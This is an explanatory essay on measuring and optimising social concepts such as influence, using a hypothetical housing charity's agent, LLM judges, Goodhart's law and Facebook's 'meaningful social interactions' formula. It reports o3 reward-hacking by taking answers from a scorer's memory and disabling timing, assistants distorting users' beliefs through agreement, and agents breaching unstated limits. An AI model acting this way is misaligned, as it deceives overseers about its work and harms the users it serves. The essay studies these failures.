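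A second experiment, with 558 people, used GPT-4's scores in place of the human ratings. Animosity was 5.5 points lower than with the popularity ranking, compared with 5.9 points lower when the human ratings set the order. GPT-4's errors about undemocratic practices evidently made little difference to this outcome.

The score's name implies more than a change in animosity, though. The first experiment also measured support for undemocratic practices, and none of the feeds changed it. The second experiment did not measure it. Jia and colleagues therefore tested for effects on two of the eight attitudes and found an effect on one, mainly among people with weak party loyalties. A platform that adopted the score to protect democracy would be relying on a link between disliking the other party and supporting undemocratic acts, and these experiments provide no evidence for that link.

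The readers also saw only political posts for a few minutes, whereas Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up only 2 to 6 per cent of real feeds. Piccardi and co-authors tested a related ranking under more natural conditions in a field experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers, using a language model to identify posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity. Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer when people saw fewer of these posts, and about two points colder when they saw more. That is less than half the effect of the artificial feed, but it occurred among everything else people were reading. Since showing more of these posts made feelings colder, whoever controls the ranking can also use the same model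 to make people more hostile.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for disempowerment in people's conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The number of options a person has does not matter, so even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. The definition also counts tenants as disempowered when their landlord persuades them that damp is normal, a case that the formulas for human power miss.

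A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for disempowerment instead. The judge rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: whether it could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user handed over moral judgements, and whether the user handed over decisions and actions that involve values. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to somebody is not disempowering in itself. Their ratings therefore measure a different concept, since a user who happily delegates many decisions can get the same rating as one who will regret it.

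The data were 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small version of Claude screened out the irrelevant ones, and a larger version rated the remaining 110,233.

| What the judge found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
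| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations on relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations on software development | under 1% |

Severe ratings on each of the other two scales occurred at rates between 0.01 and 0.076 per cent. The assistant usually distorted beliefs by agreeing with the user. In some conversations, it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution and treated everyday events as proof. Signs that users had acted against their values included sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it with words like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret something later seldom return to the conversation to say so.

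To check the judge, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. The judge chose the same level as the person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with four equally common levels, random guessing would come within one level 62.5 per cent of the time. Because there was only one human rater, the check did not measure how often two people would disagree.

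Rare events are harder to check with a small sample. A rate of 0.076 per cent is about 1,140 conversations. If the judge wrongly rated one in every 200 of the conversations it saw as severe, those errors would account for 551 of the 1,140, nearly half. A test on 50 conversations could easily miss such an error rate. In a separate test, the screening missed about 12 per cent of relevant conversations, which would tend to make the reported rates too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The large difference between relationships and software is probably more reliable, because error rates would have to differ greatly between the two topics to produce it.

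Users did not seem to mind the conversations that the judge marked as risky. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. Conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs also rated above average. Those in which users had acted against their values rated much worse, and often contained expressions of regret. People who have come to believe something false are usually unaware of it, so their approval does not show that the conversation was harmless.

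These ratings are limited evidence of what users prefer, because a thumbs up applies to the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

### A judge's score as a reward

An assistant trained directly to earn thumbs up could learn to confirm what users already believe. Developers more often use a preference model, which learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest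 from larger and larger subsets. This imitates the effect of training on those scores without changing the assistant. The share of disempowering replies changed little, so on these conversations the preference model neither encouraged such replies nor reliably prevented them.

The obvious alternative is to reward replies that a judge considers empowering. Sharma and colleagues simulated this with a scorer that always followed their judge's verdict. Such a scorer always succeeds when the same judge measures the result, so its success does not show whether users would think for themselves more. When the researchers read the verdicts, they found pairs of replies that gave identical advice but got different ratings because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on this judge could learn to add the phrase while still telling people to leave their partners.

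El and Zou trained models on the choices of audiences simulated by a language model, and most of the harms they measured rose along with the win rates. However, their judge rewarded only appeal. A rubric that also penalised false claims might have done better, as long as the judge could detect false claims. Choosing among 32 existing replies is also a milder test than training, which can produce wording that none of those replies contained.

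### Rubrics on demand

A researcher who dislikes a rubric can now ask a language model for others. Dell and Rambachan argue that this shifts the main difficulty from finding any measure that works on a large scale to choosing among many plausible ones. Their example is uncertainty about economic policy. One researcher counts newspaper articles that contain certain words, another asks a language model whether each article conveys such uncertainty, and a third includes only federal policy. All three choices are defensible, but they may give different results. A model can draft and apply the definitions, but in their view it cannot determine which one answers the researcher's question, because that takes theory and knowledge of the setting.

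The charity's trustees would face the same choice. One rubric might score the week's log for votes changed, another for how often officials asked the charity's advice, and a third for harmful plans kept off the agenda. A judge could apply all three accurately and rank the year's weeks in three different orders. The trustees can use these differences by debating the weeks whose rankings vary most, such as the week of the demolition plan. But if a funder pays the charity according to its influence score, the director could try different rubrics until the score goes up.

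## What a system makes of an instruction to gain influence

A judge with a rubric applies a definition that somebody wrote. But suppose the charity's director tells the agent to "increase our influence on city housing policy" without defining influence, then goes on leave for a week. The agent has to choose a definition itself.

### Five choices in one sentence

| What the agent has to settle | A reading the charity would accept | A reading it would reject |
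|---|---|---|
| Influence over whom? | Councillors who vote on housing | The charity's own supporters, who already agree with it |
| On what? | Evictions, rents and repairs | Any council business where a win looks easy |
| By which means? | Briefings based on the charity's research | Hints that the mailing list may hear about a councillor's divorce |
| Shown by what? | Changes that officials make to draft policies | The follower count, because the agent's tools display it |
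| When to stop? | When the week's briefings are done, or a councillor asks for no more emails | Never, because influence could always be higher |

All the rejected readings fit the ordinary meaning of "influence". If a councillor gives in to a hint about his divorce, the charity has changed his behaviour, so a dictionary would not help the agent rule out that reading. The director's instruction doesn't include her purpose or her limits, which a colleague would have learned from working with her.

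Each additional choice also makes an error more likely. If the agent has five independent choices to make and picks an acceptable reading 80% of the time, it gets all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The agent can interpret the instruction badly for three reasons. It may lack the director's concept of influence. It may have the concept, but training may have rewarded it for something else. Or the director may not have decided what she means. She would see the same bad results that week in each case, but more information about what she means would help only in the first.

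### Lacking the user's concept

The director infers the charity's standing with the council from signs such as how quickly officials return her calls, but she wants the standing itself, not just the signs. Statisticians call a quantity inferred in this way a latent variable. *The Pointers Problem*, an online essay by the AI researcher John Wentworth, argues that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world, and that this makes it hard even to say what an AI should learn.

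In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is taking place in some, but the pictures rarely show it. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. The charity's agent could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If it learned from which weekly reports the director liked, it might learn to leave out councillors' complaints.

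Her concept of influence depends on her own picture of how the council works, which may be wrong. This makes it difficult for the agent to serve the real thing and not her impression of it, though it seems obvious that it should. Suppose she thinks the council has a "mood" on housing, which the charity can improve. In fact, four councillors follow their party's orders and three decide alone, so nothing in the council corresponds to a mood. The agent will predict votes badly if it adopts her picture, but a more accurate picture contains no mood for it to improve. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. At the other extreme are concepts like "tree", which refer to a pattern that even an alien could recognise. Influence probably falls somewhere between the two.

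One reader replied to Wentworth that nobody needs a general rule for translating between people's models and an AI's. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and an AI could learn how they would want to handle that. The director might happily ask about the three independent councillors instead of the mood, but only if the agent told her about them.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, make the general case that AI systems and people need to share concepts before they can share values. An earlier paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, worked through a formal example. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody act and infers their goal:

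P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R),

where R is a possible goal and ζ (zeta) is now the observed behaviour. The method normally assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the situation. Alice would rather buy coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice thinks that all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant, and the program concludes that she prefers it. The remedy is to infer Alice's picture of the city, T̃, together with her goal:

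P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

In the test, a simulated walker crossed three small mazes without realising that she could pass through certain squares, so she reached her preferred goal only once. The usual method confidently inferred that she preferred the other goal, while the joint method inferred her preference correctly. Of 100 human participants, 70 per cent also identified it correctly, compared with at least 98 per cent in the easier cases.

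A similar calculation shows how wrong the charity's agent could be. Suppose the director did not ask to speak at any of the last three housing committee meetings. The agent starts with even odds on whether she cares about the committee, and assumes she would ask to speak at 90 per cent of meetings if she cared and 10 per cent if she didn't. After three silent meetings, it puts the chance that she cares at about 0.1 per cent. But if it allows an even chance that she doesn't know the public may speak, that figure becomes 37 per cent, and it would be worth telling her that they may.

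Rane and colleagues knew in advance what their walker might have missed, and they say that real situations have countless more features. An agent has no list of the ways a director might picture a council. However, a current language model can probably explain Dahl's and Lukes's definitions of power better than most charity directors could. It still lacks this director's concept, which it might get from her old emails or a short conversation.

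### Having the concept and pursuing something else

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes how OpenAI's o3 apparently understood its instructions and ignored them. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and stopped the scorer from measuring the true running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

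Plainer instructions hardly helped. When METR told o3 to solve a task in the intended way, or not to cheat, it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences. METR attributes this to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high reward, as exploiting a scorer often does. NIST, the American standards institute, mentions an experiment with "impossible" versions of common tests in which more capable models generally cheated more. That would be odd if models cheated because they misunderstood the task.

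An agent trained this way might raise the charity's follower count even though it could explain that the director wanted something else. Training on opinion change could similarly teach it to count every shift in opinion as a success. A longer definition of influence would not correct either habit.

METR's question is still a simple way to tell whether an agent misunderstood an instruction or learned a bad habit in training. If the director asks whether forty meetings with a junior clerk are what she wanted and the agent says yes, it may not share her concept of influence. If it says no, the problem is more likely its training. The test is imperfect, because on some other tasks o3 reliably said that its cheating fit the user's intention. A "no" also shows only that the model can judge a plan when asked, not that it did so before acting, although o3's code comments often described the trick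 openly.

All these tasks had automatic scorers. On one set of tasks, o3 cheated 0.7 per cent of the time, and it cheated more than 43 times as often on another set where it could see the entire scoring function. METR says that harder tasks or different supporting software might also explain the gap. An instruction to gain influence comes with no scorer, so an agent might be less inclined to cheat, or it might treat whatever number its tools display as the score.

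### When the user has not decided

Suppose the agent has no bad habits and is very good at working out what people mean. The director has never decided whether influence means winning votes or keeping bad plans off the agenda, and she favours whichever came up most recently. The agent looks at 20 of her past decisions and finds that she put votes first in 12 and the agenda first in 8.

The agent considers two possibilities, that she means votes and that she means the agenda, and assumes that people act on what they mean 90 per cent of the time. Each decision for votes multiplies the odds that she means votes by 9, and each decision for the agenda divides them by 9. After 20 decisions the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The agent is almost certain of something that isn't true, because it assumed she had a settled meaning.

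A better agent would add the possibility that she has no fixed view and chooses each option with equal probability. Her record is about 340 times as likely under that hypothesis as under a settled preference for votes. Learning that she is undecided is useful, but the agent still doesn't know what to do on Monday. Her past decisions don't contain the answer, so neither more of them nor a better method of reading them would help.

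The agent could try to predict what she would decide if she thought about it carefully. But she might choose the definition based on votes if she spent an hour reading the council's minutes, and the one based on the agenda if she spent it talking with the tenants whose homes the demolition plan threatened. To predict her decision, the agent has to assume one of these hours, and in doing so it chooses the definition for her. This may be quite common for contested concepts, since people can use a word for years without meeting a case that forces them to choose between its definitions.

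### Treating the instruction as evidence

Some researchers want machines to treat a stated objective as evidence about what a person wants and not as the final word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She prefers dirt paths to grass, and it never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava, so the reward doesn't penalise lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it. Their method assumes that a designer picks a reward that works well in the situations she has in mind:

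P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV).

Here V is how good the resulting behaviour would be by the true reward in those situations, and β is how reliably the designer chooses. The robot then infers the true reward from the stated one. Rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it would have produced the same behaviour on dirt and grass, so the robot should not rely on the stated reward when it encounters lava.

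The same reasoning applies to the charity. Suppose the director wrote "maximise press mentions" when publishing research was the charity's only way of getting any. She may have wanted mentions of any kind, or she may have wanted the research to reach the public, and the instruction is equally good evidence for both. The agent can now also get mentions by attacking the mayor, which would serve the first aim but not the second.

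| Plan for the week | Value if she wants any mentions | Value if she wants the research to reach people | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on evictions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attack the mayor | 30 | −5 | 12.5 | −5 |

An agent that went by the average would attack the mayor despite its doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case. For the charity's agent, that means publishing the report. In simulations, their robot avoided lava more often than one that took the reward literally. They note that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Similarly, the charity's agent might turn down an unexpected invitation to help draft the city's housing plan.

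The method needs a designer who has a true objective, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) says she "knows implicitly". The robot also has to know which situations the designer considered, its list of possible objectives has to include something close to the true one, and her mistakes have to be random, not biased in one direction. A director who types one sentence before going on leave has probably not tested it against any situation.

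In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine work for the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about the reward from what the person does, which gives it a reason to ask questions. Suppose the agent assigns a 60 per cent probability to the director meaning votes and 40 per cent to her meaning the agenda. A week spent on the right aim is worth 10 and a week on the wrong one is worth nothing. Guessing votes is worth 6 on average, while asking is worth 10 minus the value lost by interrupting her holiday, so the agent should ask if that loss is below 4. At 95 per cent certainty, it should ask only if the loss is below 0.5.

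If the director is undecided, this arrangement can fail without anybody noticing. The agent that put the odds at 6,561 to 1 would never ask her what she wants. If it did, it would treat her first reply as what she had wanted all along, though she might have replied differently the next day.

### Whether agents notice and ask

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, most agents that received incomplete instructions went ahead with the task. Wen, Dong and colleagues (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, 2026) removed details from questions for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. The table shows what three agents did with the vaguest versions of about 500 questions.

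| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |

GPT-5.4's average score for covering what the original question asked for fell from 0.61 to 0.22, yet on the other sets of questions, where the researchers could check citations, its sources supported its claims about as well as before. One question asked about a drug for bleeding in patients who had had their tonsils out. When the researchers removed the mention of those patients, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs. A report like that looks sound to a reader who doesn't notice that it answers a different question.

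Some models apparently notice that a question is ambiguous but don't ask what it means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When given the question itself to answer, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5 per cent of cases. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people find useful, which would make it another case of a model not acting on what it understands. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so these recognition rates overstate how well they could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people given ambiguous instructions in a shared task also usually acted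 on a guess, while language models sometimes asked.

Asking for missing information helps when somebody can provide it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete and removed two pieces of information from each. The model's success rate fell from 100 to 39 per cent, and rose to 81 per cent when it could question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked too often and Google's Gemini models too rarely. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that asking improved results on programming tasks by up to 74 per cent, but models didn't ask unless the prompt told them to.

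Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase can be worse than an omission. If an instruction leaves out the file, an agent may notice that something is missing, but if it mentions "the file" without saying which one, the agent often confidently picks one. "Influence" looks like such a phrase, because the director's sentence seems complete.

Vagueness about what is allowed is especially hard to spot from the results. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, with 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was unclear or missing, agents completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions. When the limits on their actions were unclear or missing, they completed only 2.1 points fewer, but the share of runs that kept to those limits fell by 73 points. Part of that fall was unavoidable, since the researchers also counted breaches of rules that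 the agent had never seen. The director's sentence doesn't mention limits either. She might come home to find the week's work finished and learn about the hint to the councillor much later. Huang and colleagues estimate that the agents' own questions would have helped them complete much of the unfinished work but would have prevented few of the breaches.

Training can make agents ask more clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompting alone made models question every request or ask questions too vague to help. They propose rewarding both the decision to ask and the quality of the question. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 84 per cent of all cases.

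None of these experiments gave an agent an instruction about a social concept such as influence or power. Most started with a complete instruction, removed part of it and scored the agent against the original. Where a simulated user answered questions, that user had the missing part. Those experiments therefore show how agents behave when an answer exists but the agents don't have it. The director's instruction may never have had a complete version. To test agents on it, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a good response to somebody who doesn't know what she means.

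A question about a particular case would probably help her more than a request for a definition. If asked "What do you mean by influence?", she is likely to give another vague answer, but she can take the trustees a question like "If our work keeps a bad plan off the agenda, should that count as much as a changed vote?" If they have no view yet, they will have to form one to answer, and the agent's choice of cases will affect what they decide. An agent that asks only about followers and press mentions, because it can count them, may get a clear answer from trustees who never thought about the agenda.

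## Why optimising a measure widens its gap from the concept

If the trustees do settle on a measure of influence and the agent tries to raise it, the measure can become less accurate even though its definition stays the same. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade, and added that the pressure also corrupts the activity being measured. A school that depends on its test scores, for example, may end up with worse teaching as well as unreliable scores.

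Neither law explains why this happens, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than random error. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an online essay that proposes the same four mechanisms, models a score U as V + X, where V is the true value and X is noise. Suppose the council scores every campaign group in the city for influence. True influence and noise are independent, each follows a bell curve around zero, and each has a variance of 1. The best estimate of a group's true influence is then

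E(V | U) = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = U / 2.

Measured in standard deviations of true influence, a group that scores 3 has an expected influence of 1.5, and luck accounts for the rest. Scores are more spread out than true influence, so about one group in 60 will reach 3.

The gap grows as the agent considers more plans. If it drafts 32 plans for the week and picks the one with the highest score, that plan will score about 2.9 on average and deliver about 1.5 in actual influence. The best of 1,000 plans will score about 4.6 and deliver about 2.3. The longer search was worthwhile despite the wider gap, because it brings the charity more influence.

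*Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form to correct, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount a high score. The discount changes the agent's choice only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, a group that scores 4 on one vote, with a noise variance of 4, has an expected influence of 0.8. By comparison, a group that averages 2 over sixteen votes has a noise variance of 0.25 and an expected influence of 1.6.

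Halving every score fails badly if some errors are huge. Suppose one plan in 1,000 sets off a fault in the counter that adds 20 points, whatever the plan's merits. Among 32 plans the fault seldom appears, and the winner's true value still averages about 1.4. Among 1,000 plans the fault probably appears at least once, and a faulty plan then wins, so the average falls to about 1.0 even though the agent has searched more plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows something similar for errors that follow a power law, where extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. If the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Repost counts may well behave like this, since a few posts get thousands of times as many reposts as a typical one.

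Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent pushes a measure outside the range in which people have observed it. Suppose charities that send councillors one, two or three briefings a month have an influence of 9, 16 and 21 on some scale. A straight line through these figures predicts about 63 for ten briefings. But if the true relation is 10b − b², where b is the number of briefings, influence peaks at five and returns to zero at ten, perhaps because councillors have blocked the sender. Ordinary plans stay within the observed range, but an agent that searches hard for a high score will tend to leave it.

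In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. The mayor may invite influential groups to her summer reception, but an agent that gets the charity onto the guest list by pestering her office has not made the charity influential. The press mentions that once tracked the charity's research are another example.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure. For example, bots raised their Klout scores by reposting one another. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) attributes this gaming to adversaries, but the system under evaluation can do it too, as OpenAI's o3 did when it took the right answer from the scorer's memory.

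### What the target leaves out

A measure with no error can still do harm if it covers only part of what people want. Suppose the charity has ten staff hours a week to split between publishing posts, at three an hour, and meeting councillors. The agent's target is the number of posts, and meetings don't count towards it. True influence is √p + 2√m, where p is the hours spent on posts and m the hours spent on meetings.

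| Hours on posts | Hours on meetings | Posts counted | True influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 24 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 3.2 |

An agent that starts with every hour in meetings increases influence at first by spending some of that time on posts. It then keeps replacing meetings with posts until no meetings are left and influence has halved. Anyone who judged the target by the first two hours would have approved of it.

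*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern is general. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A shared limit, like the ten hours, means that the attributes eventually compete. The machine's target rises with some of the attributes and omits the others. If the machine's changes to the world eventually settle, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the machine could still score higher by shifting a little from it to a counted attribute, so the changes would not yet have settled.

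That result doesn't necessarily mean disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, since the final state may still be a good one. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the person's well-being ends up below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further increase in one thing is worth less relative to what must be given up for it. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Hours of meetings can't fall below zero, so the charity's influence never drops below 3.2. The goodwill of councillors can fall much further, because a councillor who has lost patience with the charity may start working against it.

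The paper also gives the example of a recommendation feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement (described as "meaningful interactions"), the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. If none of them can go below zero, the best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. Even with a perfect measure of meaningful interactions, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality pushes each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1.

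The theorem is less informative about the early stages of optimisation, when the agent may still have unused resources. One good report can also supply material for both posts and meetings, and the two don't compete until the agent has exploited all such opportunities.

Influence is also a weak target because the charity wants it for the sake of something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, a reward that gives even slight credit for a means can make an agent give up the end. In a version of that example adapted to the charity, a changed vote is worth 100 points, but asking for one uses up the charity's standing with the council, so it can manage only one every 50 weeks. That averages 2 points a week. If a designer adds 5 points for each week of good standing, an agent scores higher by never asking for anything, and it would keep excellent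 relations with the council for years without helping any tenant.

### Optimising against a learned judge

When the target is a trained model's score, researchers call the problem reward-model over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments on it, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, then optimised a language model against those smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

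Gao and his co-authors relate their results to the four mechanisms. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. The team did not expect to see adversarial effects because their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately. They warned against extrapolating their results to models that were, and METR's tests of o3 suggest that such models existed by 2025.

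Other recent results are more mixed. El and Zou's models mostly became more harmful as they learned to win over a simulated audience. But when Sharma and colleagues chose replies by a preference model's score, the share of disempowering replies barely changed. Theorists have also begun to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal account that, unlike the simple noise model, does not assume the error is independent of the goal. The severity of a case depends a good deal on the size of the largest errors, and a judge's average agreement with human raters is little guide to that size.

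### When people learn the score

All of this can happen even if no one knows what the system is maximising. But with social concepts, the people whose behaviour is measured often find out about the measure and change what they do.

Suppose the council predicts each group's influence for the coming year and publishes the scores. Officials then send early drafts to the groups with high scores, which makes those groups more influential. If a group's influence that year is 2 + 0.6 × its published score, a score of 2 leads to an influence of 3.2. The council publishes 3.2 the following year, and the result is about 3.9. The scores settle at 5, where prediction and result agree. An auditor who compared the two would conclude that the measure was perfect, though 3 of the 5 points exist only because the council published the score. With a coefficient above 1, the scores would keep growing.

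Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020, and called a model "stable" if it best fits the behaviour it causes. A stable model need not be good. The council might prefer a city where influence did not depend on its list, but it would never get there by retraining the model on each year's results.

The philosopher Ian Hacking called a related process the looping effect. People who learn how others classify them may change in response, and the classification then has to change to fit them. Groups on the council's list might hire policy officers and tone down their protests, while groups left off it might stop answering consultations. After some years, officials would associate the word "influential" with groups that have policy officers. They might not think of a tenants' union that stops evictions by blocking doorways, and a new panel of raters would probably leave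 it out. The measure would then match ordinary usage because it had changed what people mean by "influential".

In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) treats such feedback as part of a measure's validity. She takes the idea from the testing researcher Samuel Messick, who argued that the way people define a measure changes how they use it, and so changes the world they made it for. Choices that look purely technical, such as a platform's decision to label a function "Friend", can have this effect.

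Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes an internal presentation from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee made much the same point. The employee argued that once an algorithm hid the posts a user was unlikely to care about, adding a dull acquaintance as a friend had almost no downside. Friending somebody used to mean "I care about you" and came to mean that they might one day share something of interest. Other employees disagreed in the comments. If the employee was right, friendships on the site had become weaker evidence of closeness by the time Facebook began scoring interactions partly by how close people were.

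### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook made a social concept the target of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see when they open the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told his product teams to stop aiming at relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He linked this to users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. Mosseri, who ran News Feed, gave examples in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), such as a friend asking for advice or a news story that starts a discussion. He said that goading people into commenting did not count.

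The company also had a less public reason, which was that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, according to internal documents cited in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

A team produced the first version of the formula in just over a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports these weights from an internal note dated December 2017.

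| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give different figures for replies to invitations, but otherwise the two accounts agree. The company could then multiply the total by 0.5 if the people were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A comment needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words) to count as significant, so "You people make me sick" would earn 30 points and "Congratulations!" would not.

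The weights had some research behind them. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who responded than about the type of response, which supports the multipliers. Many placed little value on reshares of their posts, yet a reshare with a few words of text still got the top weight. The company also used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. Those experiments measured what keeps people posting, which is different from what they find meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, since the note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. The weights did not depend on content either, so a quarrel and a friendly conversation of the same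 length scored the same.

A list by the online publisher BuzzFeed of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If the comments were long enough to count as significant, they would have been worth 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points even if all of them were between strangers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

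Facebook's own researchers found a mixture of effects:

- Comments fell more slowly than before, and the number of people using the site daily mostly improved.
- Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.
- In surveys from the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.
- A memo from November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative.
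- Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.
- One Polish party's media team estimated in 2019 that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change.

Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 note saying that people spent more time looking at their feeds.

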